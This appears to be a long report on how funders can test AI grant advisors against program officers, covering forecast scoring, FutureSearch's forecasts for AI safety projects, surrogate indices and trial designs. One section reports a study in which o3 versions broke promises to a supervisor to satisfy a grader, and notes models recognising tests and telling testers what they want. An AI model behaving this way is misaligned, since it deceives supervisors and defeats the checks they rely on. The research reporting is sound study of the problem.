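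Published scores allow a fair comparison between an AI and program officers only if both predicted the same events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that one model had a Brier score of 0.102 on ForecastBench in October 2025. Open Philanthropy's score was more than twice as high, at 0.217, but its forecasts answered different questions, and a forecaster can get a low score just by answering easy ones.

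The number of shared predictions a funder needs depends on how much the AI and the officer differ in accuracy. If their probabilities typically differ by 20 percentage points, the funder would need about 125 predictions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in their Brier scores. At Open Philanthropy's usual rate of three to eight predictions per grant, that is 16 to 42 grants. Detecting a difference of 0.017, the superforecasters' lead over the best models in early 2026, would take about 1,100 predictions. Both prediction counts are somewhat too low, because predictions about the same grant tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, a large foundation could detect the larger difference in about a year, while the AI model was still in use, by choosing questions that come due within months.

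### Eighteen projects for $57

In August 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, tried it on 18 AI safety projects seeking funding. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* gives three forecasts for each project, based on whether the donor gives nothing, part of the remaining request or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. For each project, the tool ran an average of 78 searches and read 39 pages.

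Each question asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside body would take a costly, publicly documented step that relied on the project's new work. Such uptake is only a proxy for the good a project does. The table shows six of the projects, with the gain per $100,000 calculated from FutureSearch's figures.

| Project and what counts as success | Request | Chance with $0 | Chance with full sum | Gain per $100,000 |
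|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians back its campaign | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| AI Safety Camp: safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| PauseAI US: ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 1.8 points |
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 points |
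| GPAI Policy Lab: one outside body uses or cites its work | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 0.6 points |
| Transluce: two labs or institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 points |

The forecast with no donation accounts for other funders stepping in, so the gain estimates what this donor's money adds. Few program officers write down that estimate. It can reverse a ranking based on prospects alone. For example, the Tarbell Center is the most likely of the 18 to succeed but is tied for the smallest gain. The forecasts also cover partial donations. The first $250,000 would raise ControlAI's chance of success by 15 points, and the next $750,000 by only another 16.

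The probabilities are hard to compare between projects because they depend largely on where someone sets the bar for success. ControlAI's 39% would be much higher if the bar were 150 parliamentarians. The outcomes also differ in impact, as FutureSearch warns, so two citations may matter more or less than ten signatures. FutureSearch left out proposals that didn't suit the question and did not contact applicants. Because the tool focuses on whether the stated event will happen, it gives less weight to warning signs that barely affect that probability, perhaps including a founder's history of treating staff badly.

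For three of the projects, FutureSearch gave the same questions to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent. The two forecasts for Transluce were close, at 21% and 25% with no donation. For ControlAI, Claude Code's forecast was 55% and FutureSearch's was 39%, because Claude Code relied on the group's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how an AI model was trained, Claude Code's forecast was 28% and FutureSearch's was 11%. Claude Code had found evidence, missed by FutureSearch's tool, that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel that advises on the European Union's AI Act and that enforcement of the relevant rules had just begun.

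The outcome in 2028 will be only weak evidence of who was right about the lab. Even if 28% is correct, there is a 72% chance that nobody takes up the lab's work, in which case the forecast of 11% gets the better score. A funder would need about 100 to 220 similar projects to have an 80% chance of showing which figure is correct, assuming the same one is correct for all of them.

FutureSearch says its forecaster has outperformed all leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions. The spring Metaculus tournament provides a little outside support for this. The average score of a bot called futuresearch would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions, and Metaculus cautions that it may have been lucky.

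### The gain that nobody can score

Suppose a donor gives ControlAI the full $1 million, and the group reaches 250 parliamentarians in time. FutureSearch forecast a 70% chance of this with the donation and 39% without it. Its 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09. A rival advisor that forecast 70% with the donation and 65% without it would get the same score, although it expected the money to add 5 percentage points and FutureSearch expected 31. If the donor gives nothing, the result tests only the 39% and 65% forecasts. Only one funding level occurs, so one of the two forecasts behind each estimated gain is never scored, and an advisor can have an excellent forecasting record without knowing which projects need the money.

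Forecasters can also confuse how well a funded project will do with how much a grant will help it. FutureSearch notes that AI agents, unless told otherwise, tend to forecast how the project does in a world where it is fully funded. In that world other funders probably liked the project, which suggests it was good to begin with, so its chances look better for reasons unrelated to this donor's money. FutureSearch gave Claude Code and its own tool the same instructions about this, but a funder writing its own prompt could easily leave them out.

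With many projects, a funder can check both kinds of forecast separately, by seeing whether success rates match the $0 forecasts for unfunded projects and the full forecasts for funded ones. But if the funder chooses projects it privately knows to be strong, those will do well even if the money adds nothing. Choosing by lottery removes this problem but requires a large sample. With 100 projects funded at random and 100 not, the difference in success rates would estimate the average gain to within about 14 percentage points. The gains that FutureSearch forecast for its 18 projects average 14 points, so even with 200 projects, a funder could barely distinguish a gain of that size from none.

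### From two years to twenty

A funder of basic research may want to know whether an advisor who predicts well over two years will also predict well over twenty. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for an answer in old forecasts of ten years or more but learned little from them.

Many past forecasts were too vague to score. A forecast from 1964 said that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or just wide use of several ordinary ones. Others were precise but hard to check. A forecast from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the two sources that might have settled it had no figures for that year. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule, such as extending the existing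 trend, to compare their forecasts with.

A funder can avoid most of these faults in a forecast it writes today. But Muehlhauser admits that most of Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts were imprecise, because defining exactly what mattered most to the decision would be impossible or take far too much work.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later provided better evidence in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts that specialists and other well-informed people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both sets of forecasts covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 set also covered which borders would change.

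| Average Brier score | Specialists in the subject | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation made clearly more accurate forecasts than non-specialists, and also beat a rule that always predicted the true average rate of change. Specialists in border disputes were no more accurate than non-specialists. Everyone became less accurate as the horizon lengthened, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

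Tetlock and colleagues say this shows that long-range skill can exist, but stress how limited the demonstration is. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and participants spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the evidence that specialists could spot future ones comes from three countries. The analysis counts each of them several times, over different periods and years, which makes the favourable result look broader than it is.

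A funder can probably learn the most from finding that an advisor has no advantage on short-term forecasts. If it predicts two-year results in a field no better than program officers do, there is little reason to expect it to do better over twenty years. If it does predict them better, that advantage may last where the causes of a grant's results are stable. A program to cut lead in paint might be such a case, because factories and regulations change slowly. The advantage may not last for grants to a new scientific field, whose success can depend on one unexpected discovery.

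Knowing which forecasters have the better record may stop being useful at very long range, because the groups' estimates can converge. The same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the first ten years, the proliferation specialists' average was 5% and the others' was 13%. The averages were 29% and 30% for 50 years, and 40% and 42% for the 100 years to 2097.

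Averaging several forecasts helped most at 25 years, so a funder with distant goals should be slower to rely on one advisor, human or AI. The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. At a constant yearly risk, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. An AI can do that arithmetic reliably, but the result is only as accurate as the original 20% estimate.

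### Chains of shorter forecasts

A funder can also divide a distant goal into steps and score forecasts of the early ones. Suppose a research grant leads to a cheap diagnostic test only if four steps succeed, each depending on the one before.

| Step | Due | Chance if the previous step succeeds | Grants out of 100 that get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prototype works | Year 2 | 60% | 60 |
| Someone funds a large trial | Year 5 | 50% | 30 |
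| The trial succeeds | Year 10 | 40% | 12 |
| Health services adopt the test | Year 20 | 50% | 6 |

The overall chance of success is 6%. By the second year, the funder can compare an AI's forecasts and an officer's with 100 results, and by the fifth year with another 60. The funder can also see which step they disagree about, which is more useful than knowing only that their overall estimates were 6% and 12%.

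Small errors compound along such a chain. If an advisor is 10 percentage points too optimistic at every step, the overall forecast rises from 6% to nearly 13%. The late steps also remain almost untested, because only 12 of the 100 grants reach the last one, and that takes ten years. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that long-range forecasts involve so many such conditions that they resemble opinion polls more than predictions.

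A chain also leaves out benefits nobody foresaw. In Tanzania, a grantee helped the government forecast its demand for amoxicillin, then later helped with forecasts for bed nets and antiretroviral drugs. Adam Salisbury of GiveWell said nobody had expected this when the grant began, and he now puts more weight on general signs of success, such as how well the grantee and the government work together. An officer who visits the ministry may notice such signs, but an advisor can't earn points for them unless someone has written a question about them.

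### Predicting a later verdict

When the final outcome is decades away, a funder can ask advisors to predict what a panel of experts will think of the grant in, say, five years. Open Philanthropy made a smaller prediction of this kind when it gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think very well of a grantee's work after two years. Muehlhauser mentions a related approach, in which a human judge later decides whether a vaguely worded forecast came true, but says it can be prohibitively expensive.

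If the panel will know everything the advisors know today, plus five years of results, and will weigh the evidence without bias, then an advisor's best prediction of the panel's estimate is the advisor's own honest estimate. An advisor who expects the panel to be more optimistic than they are already has reason to raise their own estimate. The panel's estimate is a better standard than agreement with today's reviewers, because the panel will have seen the project's early results.

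The method fails when the panel has a bias that advisors can predict. Suppose an AI estimates that a project has a 10% chance of curing a disease by 2046, but expects the panel to say 40% because the field admires the lead researcher. If the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the panel's figure, the AI can expect a penalty of 0.09 for reporting its own estimate and none for reporting 40%. A model that has read everything the experts wrote might be very good at matching their biases. A funder can reduce the incentive to do so by hiding the researchers' names from the panel, where the work allows, and by including some members from outside the field.

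Another method, reciprocal scoring, requires no panel and no waiting for results. Two groups of forecasters who can't communicate answer the same question, and each group's reward depends on how well it predicts the other's answer. Since they can't coordinate their answers, the safest guess is the answer a careful person would reach from the evidence. However, the method doesn't penalize errors that both groups share, which is a much bigger problem with AI than with people. Two copies of one model would predict each other's answers almost perfectly, even with no information about the project. Using different models would be better, but in the Swedish fellowship study even different models agreed with each other more than they did with the experts.

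## Early measures that stand in for distant outcomes

A scored forecast shows whether an advisor predicted a grant's early results, but not whether those results matter in the long run. Funders often assume they do, and judge a research grant after three years by its papers or follow-on funding because the benefit they want may be decades away. An early result used this way is a proxy. Comparing an AI grant advisor with a program officer by a proxy is informative only to the extent that the proxy predicts the long-term benefit.

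### What funders count

Each common proxy covers one step in a grant's theory of change. The table uses the example of a grant to develop a cheap diagnostic test.

| Early measure | What it suggests | What could raise it without more long-run benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones, such as a working prototype | The team did the work | Easy targets |
| Publications | The work produced findings | Splitting one study into three papers |
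| Citations | Other researchers noticed the findings | A crowded field where every paper gets more |
| Adoption | Clinics started using the test | A free trial that soon lapses |
| Policy mentions | Officials know about the test | A footnote in a report that changes nothing |
| Follow-on funding | Another funder thinks the work is worth continuing | A team that is good at applying |

Measures near the top of the table are usually available soonest, but they leave the most steps untested. Follow-on funding is less useful for comparing advisors if the next funder uses the same AI model, because that funder's decision to continue a project partly repeats the model's original assessment.

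Measures of practical use can take a very long time to collect. In *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026), Tao, Thelwall and colleagues counted how often patents cited biotechnology papers. Although they allowed at least ten years for citations to appear, about four in five of the papers that matched their search had none. A patent can also cite a paper that its inventors never used. Three language models did better than chance at identifying the papers with many patent citations. But the papers dated from 1980 to 2015, so the models' training data may have included information about which ones became important, and Tao and colleagues say the comparison doesn't show that the models can forecast.

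There is little evidence on whether academic output predicts wider benefits. RAND Europe's review of 29 grants found no correlation between the two, but a sample that small will often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.5. Even a proxy close to the final goal fails when measured badly, as GiveWell learned from the monitoring of its chlorine dispensers.

### The surrogate index

A funder with several early measures has to decide how much each should count. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use old data to set the weights. Their method has four steps:

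1. Find old cases with a known long-run outcome Y, early measures S and background facts X, such as the field or the size of the team.
2. Estimate the average Y among old cases with any given S and X. This average, written E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
3. Record S and X for the new cases, and use the index to predict Y for each.
4. Compare the average prediction for the cases that received the treatment with the average for those that did not.

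Suppose that among old grants, each extra paper went with 2 more units of long-run benefit, and each extra hospital that adopted a method went with 30 more. If a new grant leads to five more papers and one more hospital adopting its method, its index score is 5 × 2 + 1 × 30 = 40 units.

The method rests on two strong assumptions. Surrogacy means that the grant affects a project's final outcome only through its early results. Once we know those results and the project's background, knowing whether it got the grant should not improve our prediction of the outcome. Comparability means that early results are related to final outcomes in the new cases as they were in the old ones. The funded and unfunded cases must also be alike at the start, which a lottery ensures.

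When surrogacy fails, the index can give a grant too little credit or too much. It gives too little if the grant also trains young scientists who do important work elsewhere, but the early measure counts only papers. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes effects that bypass the early measure as common in practice. Hidden causes can make the index give too much credit. For example, a gifted team publishes more papers and also does more good in the long run, so the old data make papers look more valuable than they are, and the index overrates a grant that only pays for more papers. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes can mask a "surrogate paradox", in which the early measure rises while the long-run outcome falls.

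Using the index to compare advisors assumes that two projects with the same early results and background have the same prospects, whoever picked them. If officers are good at finding people who will persist for years after the money runs out, early results won't capture this, and the index will undervalue the officers' choices.

### Nine years of jobs predicted from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In a trial that began in the late 1980s, a lottery in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

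The researchers then set that answer aside and used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over the full nine years. They applied that relationship to Riverside's early data. The table compares the index with a naive estimate that assumes the early gain in employment will last.

| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
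|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Actual effect over nine years | 6.4 | 6.4 |

After six quarters the index was almost exactly right, while the naive estimate was nearly twice the actual effect. Riverside's programme encouraged people to take any job they could find, which produced a large gain that later faded. The index accounted for the fade because early jobs in the other counties had not always lasted either.

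The result is impressive, but an analyst in 1990, without the nine-year result, could not have known that six quarters would be enough. After three quarters the index was a third too low. The data also failed Athey and colleagues' own test of comparability, although the index still came out close. Among people with the same background and the same first six quarters, those in Riverside went on to work slightly less than those elsewhere, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

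The estimate also depends largely on the assumptions. Six quarters of data are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4 without surrogacy, and from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4 without comparability. Both ranges include zero, so the data alone can't show whether the programme helped or harmed.

Research funders have a harder problem still, because they may have to predict lives saved from citations, whereas GAIN's early measures included employment, which was also the final outcome. According to a World Bank blog post on the method, comparability is a bigger concern when the two sets of data come from different places, such as a job-training trial in Guatemala and employment records from Mexico. The data would be even less comparable if a foundation used its cancer grants from the 1990s to judge new grants in AI safety.

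Riverside also had a control group, which most funders don't have. Without one, the index predicts how well a funded project will turn out, but not how much of that outcome the grant caused.

### What technology companies have found

The largest tests come from online companies, which run thousands of experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict the results at 63 days. The index led to the same statistical conclusion as the real results about 95% of the time, but it missed at least a fifth of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Both figures can be true if most of the tests had no clear effect, because it is easy for the predicted and real results to agree on those. For a funder looking for rare successes,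 the misses matter more than the overall rate of agreement.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is closer to grantmaking because it tests rules for choosing whom to treat. A rule based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did better than a company's existing practice, while a rule that targeted revenue in the first one to six months had no detectable advantage over that practice. So the same early data can be useful or nearly useless for selection, depending on whether anyone has checked how they relate to the later outcome.

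*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants thought that an early measurement of the outcome itself often works at least as well as an elaborate index. This is an argument for a funder that wants fewer deaths to count deaths early on where possible, instead of building a formula out of papers and policy mentions. But the participants mostly judged a measure by whether it led to the right yes-or-no decision. GAIN's naive estimate would have passed that test because it correctly showed a positive effect, but it would badly mislead a funder ranking GAIN against other programmes.

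An index of early measures can look more certain than it is, because its margin of error reflects chance variation in the data but not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, methods that learned from ordinary user records often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. Most funders have only ordinary records to learn from.

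### When the proxy picks the wrong grants

Suppose a funder makes two types of research grant. Type A grants go to a crowded field, where papers attract citations quickly but each citation reflects only a small advance. Type B grants produce methods that fewer researchers cite but that doctors eventually use.

| | Early citations | Long-run value per citation | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
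| Type B | 4 | 5 | 20 |

Suppose a type A grant earns 10 citations in its first three years and is worth 10 units in the long run, while a type B grant earns 4 citations and is worth 20 units. If an AI chooses eight type A grants and two type B grants, they earn 88 citations and are worth 120 units. If the program officers choose three of type A and seven of type B, their grants earn 58 citations but are worth 170 units. A funder that compared citations after three years would replace the officers with the AI, even though the officers chose the more valuable grants.

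The reversal depends on the figure of 5. If a type B citation were worth less than 2.5 units, A would be the better type and the proxy would rank the two types correctly. A funder therefore needs only good evidence about whether the conversion rate is above or below 2.5, not its exact value.

A surrogate index would not correct the mistake if all the old grants were of type A. It would learn that a citation is worth 1 unit, and would value a type B grant at 4 instead of 20. The index can learn both rates if the old data include both types and X records which is which. That requires someone to have noticed that the distinction matters, and to have funded enough type B grants long enough ago.

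The workshop participants thought such reversals were rare on online platforms and mostly limited to certain kinds of change, such as those affecting content quality. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer rules against clickbait and similar material. After a month their activity was higher by most measures, but after two years it was lower. Reversals may well be more common among grants. Most platform experiments compare two versions of the same product, so a click means roughly the same thing in both, but contested grant applications are often for quite different projects, and a citation may not mean the same thing for each.

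### AI-written proposals and the papers that follow

Research on AI-assisted proposals to the NIH also shows that two reasonable early measures can give different answers. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied NIH and National Science Foundation (NSF) funding, using about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large universities and 131,000 public awards. They estimated how much of each abstract AI had written or revised by comparing its wording with abstracts from 2021 and with AI rewrites of those abstracts. They then compared proposals by the same researcher, which rules out the possibility that AI users are simply better scientists as an explanation for the results.

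Qian and colleagues found that proposals with more AI-written text were closer to work that the same agency had recently funded. Among awards, projects at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked 4 to 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness than projects at the 25th. At the NIH, the same difference in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more papers after the award, but not with significantly more papers in the most cited 5% of their field. At the NSF, the team found no clear link between AI use and either funding or papers. The contrast between the agencies remained when the team looked only at biomedical research, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026).

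A funder that counted papers would conclude that the NIH projects that were more AI-assisted were slightly better, while one that counted highly cited papers would see no clear difference. Neither funder could be confident yet. The awards began in 2023 or 2024 and the citation count stopped in November 2025, so even the oldest projects had less than three years to produce an important result. Highly cited papers are also rare, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

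The study looked at applicants' use of AI, so it doesn't show that an AI selecting grants would choose more conventional projects than officers do. Qian told Northwestern University that, as far as the team knows, both agencies rely on human reviewers. The measure of distinctiveness also comes from abstracts, so part of the change may be in how people described their ideas rather than in the ideas themselves.

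If the NIH's reviewers reward proposals that resemble earlier awards, an AI advisor trained on their decisions will probably learn to do the same. It could then look good on an early count of papers while making the funder's portfolio narrower. A funder can check for this on the day of the decision by measuring how closely the AI's choices and the program officers' choices each resemble last year's grants. A large difference would show that a simple count of papers is a risky way to decide between the two, though it wouldn't show which is better.

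### Why proxies weaken when funders select on them

Selecting grants on a proxy makes the proxy less informative about the grants selected, even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose a proxy correlates 0.7 with long-run value across all applications, and a funder chooses the top-scoring tenth. Their scores will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but their true value will average only about 1.2 above it, because some of them scored well by luck. Among these grants, the correlation between proxy and value falls to about 0.37. The funder has still chosen much better than at random, but the proxy is now a poor guide to which of its grants are best. The studies of NIH review scores had a similar problem.

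People then adapt to the measure. One workshop participant described a platform where engagement after 7 days had predicted engagement after 60. If the company starts sending users a notification every seven days, the early number rises and no longer predicts 60-day engagement as it did. Similarly, researchers who know their funder counts papers after three years can publish sooner and split their work into smaller papers.

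Training an AI on a proxy applies the same pressure much faster. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. They then tested the models on pairs from 2025, which were newer than the training papers. The best model chose correctly for 83% of these pairs, up from 72% before training. This is good evidence that AI can learn to predict citations, but the 2025 papers had had little time to collect any, so the test mainly covers early citations.

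Tong and colleagues then used one of their citation judges to train another model to propose research ideas. Three leading AI models chose its ideas over the untrained version's about four times out of five. Nobody carried the ideas out, so we don't know whether they were better research or just more like the papers a model would predict to be highly cited.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) rewards a model when its proposals resemble papers that researchers later published. The paper acknowledges that this favours mainstream work and gives an excellent idea a poor score if nobody pursued it. This is the problem of selective labels again, here affecting how the model is trained.

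An AI may also learn to aim at the grading itself. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that a grader, usually an automated one, scores highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run, before any safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy of each version that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and to teach a second copy the reverse. Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

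| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Late in training, the model's beliefs about its grader largely determined whether it did what it had said it would do.

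When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do what the developers want behaves the same as one that tries to score well, so high scores can't distinguish them. The same problem would arise if a funder trained a grant advisor to pick projects with many early citations. The advisor could do very well for years, and its weakness would matter only where early citations don't match long-run value, as with type B grants.

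The experiment involved coding tasks, not grants, and a funder that only gives instructions to a commercial model is not training it on citations. But the funder may unintentionally create some of the same pressure. If it tries ten sets of instructions each year and keeps the set whose recommended grants earn the most early citations, it is selecting for citations as training would, but more slowly.

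### Making proxies harder to exploit

Using several proxies helps if they have different weaknesses. Athey and colleagues describe a company that judges its advertisements by clicks. A misleading advertisement can get many clicks but sell nothing, and also measuring the time visitors spend on the website helps expose it. A research funder could combine citations with independent replications and requests from clinics to use a method. Papers, citations and follow-on funding make a weaker combination, because a famous laboratory tends to do well on all three.

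A funder should also keep at least one measure out of the advisor's training and instructions, and preferably hidden from applicants too. Suppose the funder holds back replication rates, and the AI's grants earn 30% more citations than the officers' grants but produce results that replicate no more often. The AI's advantage is then probably specific to citations. A held-back measure stays useful only while the funder doesn't select on it, so a funder that starts using replication rates to choose between versions of the AI needs a new one.

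One way to test an advisor is to tell it in one session that the funder will count citations and in another that the funder will count lives saved. The advisor's recommendations may reasonably change, but its prediction of how many lives each project will save should not. The test is easy to run, but passing it is weak evidence that the predictions are independent of what the funder counts. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such a contrast as a test and give the answer the tester seems to want, which is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead.

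A slower but more direct check is to look every few years at grants that are now old enough to judge, and see whether their early measures predicted how they turned out. The funder would need about 50 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, and about 195 for a correlation of 0.2. A large foundation has that many, but perhaps not in one field. This matters because Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that an index works well only for experiments of the same kind as those it came from. The old grants are also a biased sample, because funders that cut off struggling projects have little long-run data on failures. Platforms have the same gap, since they tend to stop experiments that are going very badly.

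These checks work only if the funder follows some grants to the end. The workshop's participants, whose companies have far more data than any foundation, concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment and that running even a few is worth the cost.

### Research that takes years to be noticed

Some valuable research does poorly on early measures. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) describes four patterns in how papers collect citations. Some papers are widely cited from the start and remain so, some gain citations steadily, some attract attention for a few years and then fade, and "sleeping beauties" get few citations for years before becoming widely cited. Two sleeping beauties are the 1996 paper on the lasso, a method for finding which of many variables matter, and the 1995 paper on the false discovery rate, which helps researchers limit the share of their positive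 findings that are wrong. Both methods are now standard in statistics, but a review after three years would probably have ranked both papers below some that are now rarely read.

A single project that gets no early citations but proves very valuable later can determine which advisor did better. Suppose an AI picks 20 ordinary grants, each with 10 early citations and a long-run value of 10. The program officers pick 19 like these and one that gets no early citations but is eventually worth 200. The AI's grants have more early citations, 200 to 190, but the officers' grants have more long-run value, 390 to 200.

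A surrogate index gives the same prediction to every project that has no early citations and a similar background, based on the average outcome of such projects in the past. That average includes the few that later became important, so the index may be accurate for the group as a whole. But an advisor who is good at spotting those few gets no credit for it.

A measure that favours unusual work could help balance early measures that favour conventional work. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) uses perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. A funder could calculate it as soon as an application arrives and check whether one advisor consistently avoids surprising proposals. Perplexity would be a poor target, though, because confused proposals can also be hard to predict and applicants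 could easily learn to write strangely.

The possibility of late recognition also gives advisors an excuse, because they can claim that any failed grant is ahead of its time. A funder can guard against this by asking both advisors, before a grant begins, whether they expect its value to show late, why, and by what date there should be some sign of it. If an officer marks two grants in twenty this way, the funder can check that claim later. An officer who waits until three disappointing years have passed to call all twenty slow leaves the funder no earlier prediction to check.

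## Trials that run AI and human advisors side by side

A funder that plans its comparison before a round opens can avoid many of the problems with old records and early measures. It can have both advisors assess the same applications, control who sees the AI's advice, and fund projects its officers would have turned down. Stafford (2026), in *Funder experimentation with AI*, sets three conditions for calling such a comparison an experiment. The design must allow conclusions about cause and effect, the funder must declare its main outcome and analysis in advance, and it must publish the results whatever they are.

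The table lists four designs, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Design | Comparison it answers | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's advice stays sealed until the officers have decided | AI alone against officer alone, on choices and cost only | How the AI's own picks would have done |
| A coin toss decides whether an officer sees the AI's advice | Officer with AI against officer without | How well the AI would do alone |
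| Each advisor has its own budget | AI alone against officer alone, on results and cost | How the projects would have done without the money |
| A lottery decides which contested applications get money | AI alone against officer alone, on what the grants added | How grants outside the contested group would compare |

All four designs can record what each advisor costs. A sealed run can't show whether an AI offers equal quality at lower cost, because that also depends on results. The last two designs can also replace the AI with an officer who uses AI.

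### Sealed advice

In a sealed or "shadow" run, the officers work as usual while the AI assesses the same applications. Stanford Impact Labs showed its decision-makers the AI's reports just before they settled the shortlist, but a funder that wants to compare independent judgments should withhold the reports until after the awards.

RoRI is organising a shadow experiment on desk rejection, which UKRI is leading. Agency staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, and their predictions don't affect what happens to the proposals. The experiment tests staff, but an AI could make the same predictions at little extra cost.

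Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, point out that a shadow run is enough to answer questions about the selection itself, such as how diverse the winners are or how long a decision takes. It isn't enough for judging what grants achieve, because proposals picked only by the AI get no money. It is mainly useful for planning a proper trial, because it shows how often the two advisors disagree, which determines how large the trial must be. It can also expose a hopeless AI before any money depends on it.

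### Advice for some applications and not others

Suppose a funder has 400 applications and shows its program officers AI advice on 200 of them, chosen at random. The officers fund 20 applications from each half. Nine of the 20 grants made with advice succeed, compared with six of the 20 made without it.

This comparison doesn't require knowing how the 360 rejected projects would have done. The two halves were alike at the start, so each contained about the same number of projects that would have succeeded with a grant. If the advised officers funded three more of these projects, they also failed to fund about three fewer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) develops this way of getting around the selective labels problem. The method requires that the advice affect a project only through the officer's decision, so grantees shouldn't learn whether an AI assessed them.

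A difference of nine to six could easily be luck. The design is also little help in judging an AI working alone, since a project that the AI liked and every officer refused still has no result.

### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for start-ups that work on social problems. Winners receive $10,000 and other support. Staff reject about half of all applications in a first screening. MIT Solve worked with researchers from Harvard Business School and the University of Washington to test this stage.

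*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 competition on fair access to health care. GPT-4 judged each one against MIT Solve's five criteria. Three are mostly factual, such as whether the project has a prototype. The other two call for judgement about whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to send to an outside reviewer.

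The 228 screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve's staff, judges and affiliates) and 156 students and recent graduates. Each worked, in random order, under two of three conditions: no AI advice, the AI's verdicts alone, and its verdicts with written reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application. Together the screeners made 3,002 decisions.

| | No advice | Verdicts only | Verdicts with reasons |
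|---|---|---|---|
| Applications that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with the AI, all decisions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the AI said fail | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Agreement when the AI said fail on a judgement criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Screeners who did not see the AI's verdicts disagreed with it on 46% of decisions, compared with 27% for those who did. So the advice changed about two in five of the decisions on which screeners would otherwise have disagreed with the AI. Written reasons made a clear difference only when the AI rejected an application on a criterion that required judgement, where there was the least to check.

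Screeners became stricter because the AI was strict. It passed only 42% of the applications because the researchers had set its threshold to meet MIT Solve's aim of rejecting more than half. A more lenient threshold might well have made the screeners more lenient.

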